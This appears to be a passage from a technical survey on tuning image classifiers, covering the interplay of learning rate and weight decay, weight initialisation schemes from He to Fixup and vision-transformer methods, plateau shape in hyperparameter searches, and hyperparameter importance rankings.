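Failing to tune weight decay and learning rate together lowers accuracy most when there are few images. In *Tune It or Don't Use It*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021) trained a wide ResNet on 500 CIFAR-10 images, 50 per class. A common default, learning rate η = 0.1 and weight decay λ = 0.0001, gave about 46% accuracy, while the best pair gave about 58%. Tuning only the learning rate, with weight decay fixed at a default between 0.00001 and 0.0001, left accuracy similarly far below the best result. The best settings were also close to a region where training diverged, so a careless search can choose settings that diverge.

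Brigato and colleagues then compared ordinary training with eight methods designed for small datasets. Their six datasets had 30 to 80 training images per class and covered everyday objects, birds, satellite images, skin lesions and medieval handwriting, as well as CIFAR-10. For each method and dataset, they ran a search of 100 to 250 trials over learning rate, weight decay, batch size and any settings specific to the method. They then trained ten times with the best settings on the combined training and validation images.

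| Method | Average accuracy over six datasets |
|---|---|
| Harmonic networks (preset wave-like filters) | 68.7% |
| Ordinary training, tuned | 67.9% |
| Best of the remaining methods | 64.9% |

Ordinary training with three tuned hyperparameters beat seven of the eight specialised methods. The specialised methods had more settings to tune in the same number of trials, which put them at some disadvantage, but the gap to most of them is 3 points or more. A simpler explanation is that earlier researchers had apparently tuned their own methods and left the baseline at settings that suit large datasets. Earlier papers had reported 46.5% and 52.2% for ordinary training on similar CIFAR-10 subsets with the same network, where Brigato and colleagues got 58.2%. On ImageNet with 50 images per class, they got 45.0%, compared with 26.4% for an earlier baseline. Their results for the specialised methods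 were much closer to the published ones.

The ridge is also partly visible in the winning settings. Across all methods and datasets, the logarithms of the best learning rate and the best weight decay had a correlation of −0.58, so a higher best learning rate tended to go with a lower best weight decay. The correlation would be stronger if the best product of the two did not differ between datasets and methods.

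For ordinary training, the best learning rates ranged from 0.0007 to 0.0074, a factor of about ten, and the best weight decays from 0.0004 to 0.018, a factor of more than forty. A follow-up, *Image Classification with Small Datasets* (2022), reports the same ranges and the same negative relation. In these searches, the best weight decay differed more between datasets than the best learning rate did, yet most published recipes for small image datasets vary the learning rate widely and leave weight decay at a default.

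## Initialisation: the scheme, the scale and the random draw

Initialisation involves three separate choices. The scheme is the rule that gives the distribution of the starting weights in each layer. The scale is a multiplier applied to all of them. The random draw is the set of numbers that one seed produces under that rule. A bad scheme can stop a network from training at all. A bad scale can reduce accuracy by many points, though under some training recipes it has no effect, and the random draw barely changes average accuracy.

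### The variance rule

Each unit in a layer multiplies n inputs by n weights and adds up the products. In a convolutional layer with k × k filters and c input channels, n = k²c. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, worked out how large the random weights should be if the signal is to keep its size from layer to layer. With independent weights w of mean zero, the variance of one output y in layer l is

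Var(yₗ) = n · Var(w) · E(x²)

The inputs x are the previous layer's outputs after the ReLU activation. Those outputs are symmetric around zero, so setting the negative ones to zero removes half of their mean square, and E(x²) = ½Var(yₗ₋₁). Substituting this gives

Var(yₗ) = ½n · Var(w) · Var(yₗ₋₁)

The variance stays constant when ½n · Var(w) = 1, so the weights need a standard deviation of √(2/n). For 3 × 3 filters with 64 input channels, n is 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 and the standard deviation is 0.059.

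Any error in Var(w) multiplies at every layer. The table follows a signal through 50 layers.

| Variance of the weights, relative to the rule | Variance of the signal after 50 layers | Typical size of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Half | × 0.0000000000000009 | × 0.00000003 |
| 10% too small | × 0.005 | × 0.07 |
| Correct | × 1 | × 1 |
| 10% too large | × 117 | × 10.8 |

A variance that is 10% too large makes the standard deviation only 5% too large, yet it makes the output about eleven times too large. The gradient grows in the same way as it passes back through the layers. The gradient for a weight is the product of the signal entering its layer and the gradient arriving from above, so every layer's gradient is about 10.8 times too large, and a learning rate that suited the correct scheme would probably be far too high.

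The first row of the table corresponds to the older Xavier scheme, which assumes that activations are linear and uses a variance of 1/n, half of what ReLU needs. In a 14-layer network, that makes the signal 128 times too small, yet He and colleagues measured almost the same ImageNet error with Xavier (33.90%) as with their own rule (33.82%). A 22-layer network also trained with either scheme, though it started improving later with Xavier. At 30 layers, where the signal is about 33,000 times too small, training stalled completely with Xavier but worked with the new rule. For plain networks, then, the scheme mostly determines whether training works and has little effect on final accuracy.

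### What normalisation and shortcuts change

A normalisation layer resets the signal to a standard size, so errors no longer multiply from one layer to the next. The scale of the weights feeding such a layer then affects only how fast their direction changes, for the reason given in the argument for the ridge. Lobacheva, Kodryan and colleagues (2021) describe the consequence in *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training with Batch Normalization*. In a network made only of such weights, doubling every initial weight has the same effect as dividing the learning rate η by four and multiplying the weight decay λ by four. Changing the initial scale in these networks therefore moves the starting point along the ridge on which ηλ is constant, so the scale is not an independent hyperparameter.

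Each block of a ResNet has a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output, so the signal cannot vanish even if the blocks' weights are tiny, but it can still grow too large. With a standard initialisation scheme and no normalisation, each block's output has about the same variance as its input, so the sum has about twice as much. Over the 54 blocks of a ResNet-110, the variance would grow by a factor of about 2⁵⁴, making the signal about 130 million times larger. If a normalisation layer instead holds each block's output at a variance of 1, the variance after 54 blocks is only about 55.

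Zhang, Dauphin and Ma (2019), in *Fixup Initialization*, removed the normalisation layers and repaired the scheme instead. Fixup has three rules:

1. Set the last layer of every block, and the final classification layer, to zero. Each block then starts by passing its input along unchanged.
2. Initialise the other layers in a block as usual, then multiply their weights by L^(−1/(2m−2)), where L is the number of blocks and m the number of layers in each. For ResNet-110, with two layers per block, the factor is 1/√54, or 0.14.
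3. Add one learned multiplier to each block and a single learned bias before each layer and activation.

Fixup's second rule was both necessary and sufficient for training extremely deep networks. With a learning rate of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, Fixup matched batch normalisation after one epoch at every depth up to 10,000 layers, while two simpler rescaling methods failed beyond 100 layers. A ResNet-110 with ordinary Xavier initialisation and no normalisation would not train even at a learning rate of 0.01.

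*On residual network depth* (2025) describes SkipInit, which also rescales the blocks at initialisation. It cites an analysis of very deep linear networks in which each block has to be scaled by 1/√depth, the same factor Fixup uses for two-layer blocks. In *Geometry, Not Statistics*, Zaied (2026) replaced each batch normalisation layer in a ResNet-18 with a bounded function that has two learned parameters. This network reached 80.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100, against 80.7% for the ordinary network. Replacing the ReLUs as well raised accuracy to 83.0%, so the gain came from the new activations or from combining the two changes. The new network also trained with batches of a single image.

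### Accuracy at different scales

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough recent test of scale in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*. They trained a ResNet-9 with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, drawing weights with a standard deviation of a/√n and varying a from 0.1 to 2.5. He initialisation corresponds to a = 1.41. The main experiment had 6,250 runs, covering five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten seeds. The table gives test accuracy for plain SGD with a batch size of 128, 300 epochs and no augmentation. Some rows come from a single seed.

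| Learning rate | Weight decay | a = 0.1 | a = 1.0 | a = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 85.0% | 67.5% | 58.6% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 88.1% | 75.6% | 64.3% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.8% | 77.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 88.4% | 78.5% | 71.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 89.1% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 88.6% | 88.4% | 88.4% |

In the first row, accuracy falls by more than 26 points as the scale rises, even though every network fitted over 99.5% of its training images. Training for 5,000 epochs did not close the gap. Enough weight decay removed it, as did the standard recipe (learning rate 0.1, momentum 0.9, weight decay 0.0005, augmentation, 200 epochs), which gave 94.2% at both a = 0.1 and a = 2.5.

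Das and colleagues describe this as networks remembering or forgetting their initialisation. Much of it can also be explained by the learning rate. Under the equivalence that Lobacheva and colleagues prove, a network trained without weight decay with a = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001 should behave like one with a = 1.0 and a learning rate of 0.1. In the table, these score 85.0% and 84.8%. The match is worse for the run with a = 2.5 at a rate of 0.01, which should behave like a = 0.79 at 0.001 and score around 70%, but scored 64.3%. This may be because the classification layer has no normalisation after it, so the equivalence does not cover its weights. Still, large initial weights seem to hurt here mainly because they make the steps too small, a regime in which Lewkowycz also found worse solutions.

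Adam, AdamW and Muon were far less sensitive in the same test, with spreads of 4.0 to 4.7 points at a batch size of 128. Weight decay cannot be the reason, because Adam had none. A likelier reason is that Adam's steps do not shrink with the gradient. Over 94,000 steps with a cosine schedule starting at 0.001, random moves as large as the learning rate add up to about 0.2, while a typical initial weight at a = 2.5 in a layer with 576 inputs is only 0.1, so the starting value soon becomes a small part of the weight. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) gives similar evidence for fully connected networks. Initialisation strongly affected training under SGD, but hardly changed the size of the updates once the network had normalisation layers and was trained with Adam.

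A bad initialisation scale does more harm in deeper networks. With SGD at the low learning rate, a ResNet-56 at a = 2.5 reached only 47.1% accuracy on the test images and about 61% on its training images, so it could not fit even those.

### How long the initial norm lasts

Under plain SGD, the weights approach their balance length with a time constant of 1/(4ηλ) steps, as given earlier. With batches of 128 and η = 0.1, the time constant is about 13 CIFAR-10 epochs at λ = 0.0005 and 64 epochs at λ = 0.0001.

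One time constant is rarely enough, because the weights may start far from balance. If w* is the balance value and w₀ the start,

|w|⁴ = |w*|⁴ + (|w₀|⁴ − |w*|⁴) · e^(−4ηλt)

The next table uses this to calculate how long the norm takes to come within 5% of balance at a constant learning rate of 0.1.

| Initial length, relative to balance | Time constants needed | Epochs at λ = 0.0005 | Epochs at λ = 0.0001 |
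|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.6 | 21 | 104 |
| Twice | 4.2 | 54 | 271 |
| Five times | 8.0 | 102 | 510 |

In a normalised network, weights that start with too small a norm recover quickly, while those that start with too large a norm shrink only as fast as weight decay allows. If the right scale is uncertain, it is therefore safer to choose one that is too small. Short runs depend more on the initial scale than long ones, and a 30-epoch tuning run may favour a learning rate that only compensates for the starting norm. The tenfold speed-up from momentum is one reason the standard recipe tolerates a poorly chosen initial scale.

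The calculation agrees reasonably well with the results of Das and colleagues. At a learning rate of 0.01 with a cosine schedule, their runs lasted about two time constants at λ = 0.001, and a gap of 17 points remained. At λ = 0.005, the runs lasted about nine time constants, and the gap was under one point.

Lobacheva and colleagues saw the same process directly. They trained small convolutional networks and ResNet-18s for 1,000 epochs at constant learning rates, with λ = 0.001 and no momentum. Many runs began with what they call a warm-up stage (unrelated to learning-rate warm-up), in which the weights moved from their initial norm towards the norm that suited the settings. This stage lasted longer at lower learning rates. The formula gives a time constant of 6 epochs at η = 0.1 and 640 epochs at η = 0.001, and at 0.001 the norm indeed did not fall far enough in 1,000 epochs for the next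 stage to begin.

In that next stage, the weight norm cycled instead of reaching a steady balance. Once the network fitted its training images, the gradients became tiny and weight decay kept shrinking the weights. The steps grew relative to the weights until training broke down, the norm jumped, and the cycle started again. The formula's assumption of constant gradients fails in this stage. Ordinary recipes seldom reach it, because augmentation keeps the gradients from vanishing and the learning rate falls before the cycle can start.

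Layers also lose their initial scale at different speeds. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) reports that weight decay, at four strengths from 0.01 to 0.1, shrank the weights of layers followed by normalisation much faster than those of the output layer. A poorly scaled output layer may therefore affect training for longer than a poorly scaled hidden layer.

### Schemes for vision transformers

Das and colleagues conclude that designing an initialisation for higher final accuracy does little to raise it once the recipe includes enough regularisation. Their evidence covers only ResNets on CIFAR-10. Several 2025 and 2026 studies found that the initialisation scheme still changes accuracy in vision transformers after full-length training.

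A transformer's attention layers let each image patch collect information from the others, using three weight matrices called query, key and value. The default scheme draws them from a truncated normal distribution. Mimetic initialisation, from 2023, imitates patterns found in the attention weights of trained transformers. Saratchandran and Lucey (2026), in *Conditioned Initialization for Attention*, start the value matrix as an identity matrix and the other two with orthonormal columns, so that none of them stretches some directions more than others. In theory, they show only that this lowers an upper bound on how unevenly the layer responds to changes in its weights, but they also measured the response during training and found it more even.

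In *Procedural Core*, Shinnick, Internò and colleagues (2026) train a small transformer of about a million weights to complete sequences of nested brackets, then copy its weights repeatedly to fill an 85-million-weight network. The table compares the two studies' ImageNet results for ViT-Base.

| Scheme | Shinnick and colleagues (mean of three seeds) | Saratchandran and Lucey |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 77.6% | 80.3% |
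| Mimetic | 79.5% | 80.5% |
| Conditioned | – | 81.5% |
| Procedural Core | 79.8% | – |

Mimetic initialisation gained 1.9 points in one study and 0.2 in the other. The second study's default network was already 2.7 points better, so a stronger recipe may leave less for the scheme to add, as Das and colleagues would predict. But conditioned initialisation still gained 0.9 to 1.2 points on all five transformer designs that Saratchandran and Lucey tried. They report no spread over seeds. These gains are large compared with the usual σ of about 0.1 on ImageNet, but σ may be larger with non-default schemes. Shinnick and colleagues measured a σ of 0.7 points for mimetic initialisation and 0.6 for their own scheme, against 0.2 for the default. Even with only three seeds, a measured σ of 0.6 is hard to reconcile with a true σ of 0.1. The order of the two non-default schemes in their results is therefore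 unsettled, but the advantage of both over the default is fairly clear.

Both comparisons used one training recipe for all schemes. The scheme can shift the best learning rate, so part of any gain could come from a scheme suiting that recipe better.

The scheme matters more on small datasets. For ViT-Tiny, Saratchandran and Lucey report the following accuracies.

| Dataset | Default | Mimetic | Conditioned |
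|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 26.7% | 47.7% | 47.7% |
| Flowers | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.7% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.4% | 93.6% | 94.1% |

*Towards Autoregressive Neural Network Parameter Generation* (2026) uses a trained model to generate initial weights, which raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 67.6% to 71.5% for a ViT-S/16 and from 68.6% to 69.2% for a ViT-B/16. These gains may not hold with a better training recipe, since the smaller ViT-Tiny in the table above reached 92.4% with default weights. *IDInit* (2025) reports an average gain of 0.55 points on ImageNet across ResNets and a vision transformer, and about seven fewer epochs to reach 60% accuracy.

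### The random draw

Two seeds under the same scheme and scale produce networks with very different weights. Part of this difference is meaningless, because the channels of a layer can swap places without changing the network's predictions. But the predictions differ too, and in Summers and Dinneen's experiments, two networks with about 90% accuracy disagreed on more than a tenth of the test images. Lobacheva and colleagues used such differences to judge whether two networks had reached the same solution, because averaging the predictions of two independently initialised networks lowers the error, while averaging those of two copies of one solution does not.

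The random draw has little effect on average accuracy. Under the standard recipe with a batch size of 128, the ten seeds of Das and colleagues had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, mostly from chance differences in how borderline images were classified. If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.149 points on the test set and 0.033 on unlimited images, as in Jordan's CIFAR-10 figures, the seed that scores best of ten on the test set should beat the average by only about 0.01 points on new images. Averaging the predictions of two seeds is a much better use of the second run than picking the better seed.

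The exception is a recipe close to instability. With the same standard recipe but batches of 16, some runs nearly diverged in the first epoch and never fully recovered. Accuracy at a = 0.1 averaged 86.5%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Das and colleagues suggest learning-rate warm-up to prevent this, which is more sensible than searching for a seed that trains well.

### Starting from pretrained weights

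Fine-tuning starts from weights that another training run produced instead of a random draw, and the gain depends on which weights are copied. *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference* (2026) copies weights from a pretrained vision transformer into versions with a cheaper form of attention. Copying only the attention weights left accuracy near that of a random start, while copying only the fully connected layers between the attention layers raised it far above that level for all five forms of attention and on every dataset. Copying all the weights raised accuracy further.

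Pretrained weights help only as long as training does not erase them, so the best learning rate is lower than when training from scratch. At its balance rate of √(2ηλ) radians per step, plain SGD turns a weight vector about 40 degrees from its starting direction over one time constant, if successive turns are independent. At the usual settings for training from scratch, one time constant is 13 CIFAR-10 epochs. If the learning rate is ten times smaller and the weights are still at their old length, the vector turns only about 4 degrees in the same number of steps.

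People usually start fine-tuning at learning rates between a tenth and a hundredth of those used for training from scratch. The right factor depends on the task and the amount of new data, so it needs its own sweep. The new classification layer starts from random weights and often gets a larger learning rate than the rest of the network.

The best learning rate for fine-tuning may differ between two pretrained versions of the same network. If the weight vectors in one version's normalised layers have twice the norm, SGD needs four times the learning rate to change their direction equally fast, and Adam needs about twice the rate.

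## Whether good settings form a plateau or a single point

Most of the sweeps described so far varied one or two hyperparameters and held the rest fixed. A real search often varies six or eight at once and produces a long list of configurations and scores, which shows the shape of the accuracy surface as well as the best configuration. If one configuration in three scores within half a point of the best, the tuner doesn't need to reproduce the best settings exactly. If only one in a thousand does, a small change to any of several settings may lower accuracy noticeably.

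A plateau is a region of configurations whose mean accuracies lie within a chosen tolerance δ of the best. The share of randomly drawn configurations that fall inside it measures its size, but how fast that share shrinks as δ decreases is more informative. The share itself depends heavily on the search ranges, because doubling the range of learning rates (on a log scale) by adding useless values halves it.

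### Counting configurations near the top

Lourie and colleagues worked out the answer for a random search that draws each hyperparameter evenly over its range, on a log scale for settings such as the learning rate. At the highest point of a smooth surface the slope is zero, so close to that point the surface looks like an upside-down bowl:

g(x) ≈ g* − ½(h₁u₁² + h₂u₂² + … + h_γu_γ²)

Here g* is the mean accuracy of the best configuration. Each u is the distance from the optimum along one independent direction, which may mix several hyperparameters. Each h is the curvature in that direction. Directions in which accuracy does not change, such as along a perfect ridge of constant ηλ, have no curvature and drop out of the sum. The number of directions left, γ, is the effective number of hyperparameters.

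A configuration lies within δ of the best if

½(h₁u₁² + … + h_γu_γ²) ≤ δ

This inequality describes an ellipsoid that extends a distance √(2δ/h) in each direction. Its volume is proportional to the product of those γ distances, and therefore to (√δ)^γ. Random draws are spread almost evenly over such a small region, so the share of configurations inside it is proportional to its volume:

share within δ = (δ/Δ)^(γ/2)

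The constant Δ depends on the curvatures and the search ranges. Halving δ multiplies the share by 2^(−γ/2), which is a half when γ = 2 and a sixteenth when γ = 8. The table shows this effect for four invented searches, each with 20% of configurations within one point of the best.

| γ | Within 1 point | Within 0.5 points | Within 0.1 points | Average number of draws to get within 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
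| 1 | 20% | 14% | 6.3% | 16 |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 2% | 50 |
| 4 | 20% | 5% | 0.2% | 500 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.25% | 0.002% | 50,000 |

At a tolerance of one point, all four surfaces seem to have an equally wide range of good settings, but at 0.1 points the surface with γ = 8 has practically only one. After 10 random configurations, the best one tried would typically be 0.33 points below the optimum at γ = 2 and 0.76 points below at γ = 8. After 100, the gaps would be 0.03 and 0.43 points.

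### Adding seed noise

A search sees only the noisy scores Y = g(x) + E. A run scores within δ of g* if its configuration's mean is at most δ + E below g*. The share of runs that do so is therefore the earlier formula averaged over the noise:

share of runs scoring at least g* − δ = average over E of ((δ + E)/Δ)^(γ/2)

Negative values of the term in brackets count as 0, and values above 1 count as 1. Lourie and colleagues call the resulting distribution of scores the noisy quadratic. It has four unknowns (g*, Δ, γ and σ), and fitting it to the better scores of a random search estimates all of them.

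This example assumes that γ = 2, that 20% of configurations are within one point of g*, and that σ is 0.12 points, as for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Noise then barely changes the share of configurations within a given tolerance of g* when the tolerance is above about 2σ. The share within 0.24 points is 4.8% with or without noise, while noise raises the share within 0.1 points from 2.0% to 2.3%. About 1% of runs score above g*, although no configuration has a mean that high, so a search of 200 configurations would contain about two such runs.

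### What 1,024 ResNet-18s showed

Lourie and colleagues tested the formula on ImageNet with 1,024 random configurations of ResNet-18. They used SGD with momentum and a schedule that raises the learning rate to a peak and then lowers it.

| Hyperparameter | Range searched |
|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 0.005 to 50, log scale |
| Position of the peak | 0 to 80% of the way through training |
| Momentum | 0.7 to 1.0 |
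| Weight decay | 0.000001 to 0.001, log scale |
| Batch size | 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 |
| Epochs | 20 to 100 |
| Label smoothing | 0 to 0.5 |
| Blurpool (blurring before the network shrinks the image) | on or off |

These ranges are wide enough to include learning rates hundreds of times too high for ordinary use and momentum near 1.0, which makes training unstable. Even so, the best 34% of configurations followed the noisy quadratic closely, and the fitted curve stayed inside the 95% confidence bands around the observed scores. The plateau is much smaller than this 34%. The 34% covers the whole region where the surface is bowl-shaped enough for the formula to work, including settings that score well below the best.

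Retraining selected configurations 128 times showed that the assumption of normal noise with a constant σ also held in this region. In two searches on text models, the formula covered 44% and 57% of configurations.

To see whether γ depends on the network, they repeated the search on AlexNet from 2012, ResNet-18, and the much newer ConvNeXt Tiny. They kept the same search ranges but always turned blurpool off, because ConvNeXt has no layer that could use it. This left seven hyperparameters to search, with about 500 runs per network. The formula fitted the best 18% of configurations for AlexNet, 36% for ResNet-18 and 20% for ConvNeXt, and the estimate of γ was 2 for all three.

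Near the optimum, accuracy therefore behaved as if it depended on two quantities instead of seven. Lourie and colleagues suggest that γ depends more on the choice of hyperparameters and ranges than on the network. This seems plausible, and two related text models also shared a γ of 1, but the image evidence comes from only one search space. The fit does not identify the two directions, which may differ between the networks.

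The best ConvNeXt in the search reached 74.9%, compared with 82.1% in the paper that introduced the network, because 100 epochs are too few for it. The search therefore found a plateau for short training, and the best settings may be different for longer training.

γ also may not be a literal count of hyperparameters, because the derivation assumes that the optimum is inside the search range. For a setting such as the number of epochs, the best value is probably the largest one allowed. At an edge, accuracy falls off in a straight line instead of a curve, so the ellipsoid's reach in that direction is proportional to δ instead of √δ. A single hyperparameter of this kind adds 2 to γ, and could in principle account for a γ of 2 by itself.

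### Estimating γ from an ordinary search

Lourie and colleagues provide software, *opda*, that fits the whole distribution, and they choose by eye the score above which the fit applies. For ResNet-18, 48 runs were enough to place that threshold at about 69.8% accuracy and to project, with confidence bands, how the search would continue.

A rougher estimate needs only two counts. If N₁ configurations score within δ₁ of the best mean and N₂ score within a smaller tolerance δ₂, then

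γ ≈ 2 · ln(N₁/N₂) / ln(δ₁/δ₂)

Suppose 80 of 200 random configurations lie within 2 points of the best and 20 lie within 0.5. The estimate of γ is then 2 × ln 4 / ln 4 = 2. The count of 20 could easily have been 16 or 24, which would give 2.3 or 1.7, so the method easily distinguishes γ = 2 from γ = 8 but cannot distinguish 2 from 3 with much confidence.

The estimate is sensitive to the reference score. If the tuner measures tolerances from the observed winner, and the winner's score is 0.2 points too high through luck, the two tolerances are really 1.8 and 0.3 points, the counts become about 72 and 12, and the estimate rises to 2.6. Retraining the top few configurations gives a better reference. Both tolerances should also be at least 2σ. The configurations must come from random search or a full grid, because search programs that concentrate on promising regions produce many good configurations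 whatever the shape of the surface.

### Complete grids of small networks

Random search samples the surface too thinly to show whether it has one peak or several. Huang and Li (2023), in *On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models*, instead trained every configuration in a grid. Their grid for convolutional networks had 6,480 configurations, and they evaluated each one on six image tasks: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and four sets of small greyscale pictures of digits, Japanese characters or clothes. The grid combined five learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.005, four dropout rates, two batch sizes, three activation functions, batch normalisation on or off, and three settings each for the number of convolutional blocks and the widths of two kinds of layer.

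Two configurations are neighbours if they differ by one grid step in one hyperparameter. A local optimum is a configuration that beats all its neighbours, and its basin is the set of starting points from which always moving to the best neighbour leads to it. Huang and Li also measured how often a step to a neighbour changes the score by less than 0.1%, and whether such steps become more common near the best configuration.

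They ran the same analysis on models for tabular data, over 1,500 surfaces in all, and found much the same shape. Neighbouring settings had similar scores. Many surfaces had a single peak, and any other peaks usually had small basins, so a tuner would rarely get stuck in one. Harmless changes to the settings became more common closer to the optimum, which fits a peak with a flat top.

The choice of grid contributed to this result. Huang and Li chose commonly used ranges and left out hyperparameters that had no obvious effect. Their largest learning rate was only fifty times the smallest, so the grid probably avoided most of the region where training diverges, including the fractal border that Sohl-Dickstein mapped. Leaving out unimportant hyperparameters made the surfaces look less flat, because including them would have added directions in which performance doesn't change. Seed noise also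 makes equally good neighbouring settings look different, so the true surfaces are probably flatter than the measured ones.

Surfaces are rougher in architecture search, where the tuner varies the network's wiring. Huang and Li analysed NASBench-101, a public table of the CIFAR-10 accuracies of several hundred thousand small convolutional networks. They found 5,908 local optima among 359,000 of these networks, and only 7.5% of single changes to a network's wiring or operations altered accuracy by less than 0.1%. Most of these local optima are still good. A tuner who starts from a random network and repeatedly moves to its best neighbour has a 50% chance of finishing above 94.3% accuracy, which is better than 98.6% of the networks in the table. The search takes about three moves on average, but it needs a lot of compute because each move requires training every neighbour.

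### Tuning one hyperparameter at a time

If the surface has one broad peak, a tuner might do well by setting each hyperparameter just once, in turn. Pushak and Hoos (2022), in *AutoML Loss Landscapes*, tested this on eight tuning problems. They started from the worst configuration in a grid and went through the hyperparameters in random order, trying every value of each while holding the others fixed and keeping the best. For seven problems, every order they tried ended in a configuration whose confidence interval overlapped that of the best one. For the eighth, which had no usable intervals, five of the six possible orders found the exact optimum.

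A two-hyperparameter bowl explains why this works so well. Let u and v be the distances of two settings from their best values, in units where an error in either one alone costs u² or v² points. If they interact with strength ρ, between −1 and 1, the total loss is

u² + v² + 2ρuv

Tuning u first, with v stuck at its starting value v₀, gives u = −ρv₀. Tuning v next gives v = ρ²v₀, and the loss that remains is

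ρ²(1 − ρ²)v₀²

The remaining loss is zero without interaction. It is also zero at ρ = 1, a perfect ridge, because the first step reaches the ridge, where every point is equally good. The worst case is ρ² = ½, which leaves a quarter of v₀². So if a bad weight decay would lose 2 points on its own, tuning the learning rate and then weight decay leaves a loss of at most 0.5 points, and a second pass leaves at most about 0.2. On an imperfect ridge, a single pass moves quickly onto the ridge but barely along it.

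The evidence from Pushak and Hoos is weaker for image classifiers than this argument suggests. They tested no neural networks on images. Their only image problem was logistic regression, a linear classifier, on MNIST, with two scores per configuration. A 95% interval from two scores extends about nine standard deviations to each side, so a configuration could be clearly worse and still count as tied. On the same problem, the response to the regularisation strength was rugged and steepest near its best value, rather than flat.

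They also tested directly whether a surface with a single basin could pass through all the confidence intervals. It could for five of the seven problems with usable intervals. In the other two, fully connected networks on tabular data, it missed the intervals of only 3 and 41 of the 62,208 configurations. None of the eight surfaces was convex (bowl-shaped throughout), so methods that assume convexity are safe only near the optimum.

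### Which hyperparameters matter

γ gives the number of directions that matter near the optimum but does not name them. The usual tool for naming them is functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which van Rijn and Hutter (2017), in *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets*, applied to many datasets in turn. It splits the variation in accuracy across a search into parts that belong to single hyperparameters and parts that belong to combinations.

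The calculation has four steps.

1. Collect the scores of many configurations and fit a model to them, usually a random forest (an average of many decision trees), to predict the score of any untried configuration.
2. For each value of a hyperparameter, average the predicted accuracy over all settings of the others. The resulting curve is the marginal.
3. Divide the variance of the marginal by the total variance. This is the hyperparameter's importance.
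4. Do the same for pairs, after subtracting what the two hyperparameters explain separately. What remains is their interaction.

When good settings lie along a ridge, both hyperparameters can look unimportant. Suppose a low learning rate gives 90% accuracy with weak weight decay and 94% with strong, while a high learning rate gives 94% with weak and 90% with strong. Averaged over the other hyperparameter, accuracy is 92% at every setting, so each hyperparameter has zero importance on its own and all the variation comes from their interaction. Someone who looked only at the individual importances would see no reason to tune either one.

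The search range has an even larger influence. In this invented example, the tuner varies the learning rate and label smoothing together.

| Learning rate | No label smoothing | Label smoothing of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.0% | 94.6% |
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 60.0% | 60.0% |

Across the first two rows, label smoothing explains 90% of the variance and the learning rate 10%. Including the third row, whose settings no one would use, raises the learning rate's share to over 99.9% and lowers label smoothing's to about 0.02%.

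In *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Klein and Hutter (2019) measured hyperparameter importance for real networks on tabular data. A few combinations of settings had such high errors that interactions accounted for nearly all the variance, and each hyperparameter looked unimportant on its own. They recommend computing importance from only the best configurations, which is closer to what someone tuning a network needs.

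### Rankings for image networks

Sharma, van Rijn and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperparameter Importance for Image Classification by Residual Neural Networks*, used functional ANOVA to study ResNet-18 on ten image datasets, including CIFAR-10, skin-cancer images, house numbers and fruit. They drew 200 configurations of twelve hyperparameters for each dataset. The initial learning rate ranged from 0.000001 to 1 (or to 0.1 for some datasets), momentum from 0 to 1, and weight decay from 0.000001 to 0.01.

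The initial learning rate, weight decay and momentum ranked highest in importance, the number of epochs ranked fifth, and data augmentation was near the bottom. When Sharma and colleagues ranked hyperparameters by the gap between the highest and lowest points of the marginal instead of its variance, epochs rose to second place behind the learning rate. Very short training gives poor results, but the variance is small because most of the epoch range lies on the flat part of the curve.

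The low rank of augmentation is misleading, given how much accuracy Jordan's CIFAR-10 recipe lost without it. In Sharma and colleagues' data, no marginal accuracy on CIFAR-10 exceeded 80%, although the best configuration reached 93.3%. The averages therefore mostly describe poor networks, and the ranking is best read as a list of settings that can ruin training. Sharma and colleagues also question whether functional ANOVA can detect the settings that matter for fine-tuning a good model.

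Wang, Nabney and Golbabaee (2024), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Importance Assessment for CNNs*, trained over 10,000 small convolutional networks on ten image datasets. They used functional ANOVA and N-RReliefF, which compares each configuration with its nearest neighbours to find which hyperparameters tend to differ when accuracy does.

| Hyperparameter | Range | Weight, N-RReliefF | Weight, functional ANOVA |
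|---|---|---|---|
| Number of convolutional layers | 1 to 3 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 to 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Dropout rate | 0 to 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Optimiser | Adam or SGD | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Epochs | 1 to 10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Batch size | 32 to 256 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

The two methods ranked the hyperparameters in almost the same order but gave very different importance values, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the values. Much of the result comes from the ranges tested. Dropout at 0.9 discards nine tenths of a layer, which would hurt almost any network, and ten epochs are too few for the slower settings to catch up. Wang and colleagues also list importances for pairs of hyperparameters, but they compute these from the individual importances, so the list contains no information about interactions.

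Neither ranking shows whether to raise or lower a setting. *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) makes this criticism of functional ANOVA, which only attributes variance. The marginals are worth plotting because they show the direction, averaged over all the other settings. In the plots from Sharma and colleagues, too much weight decay or momentum did more harm than too little, and learning rates between 0.001 and 0.01 generally did well.

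### How far good regions carry over

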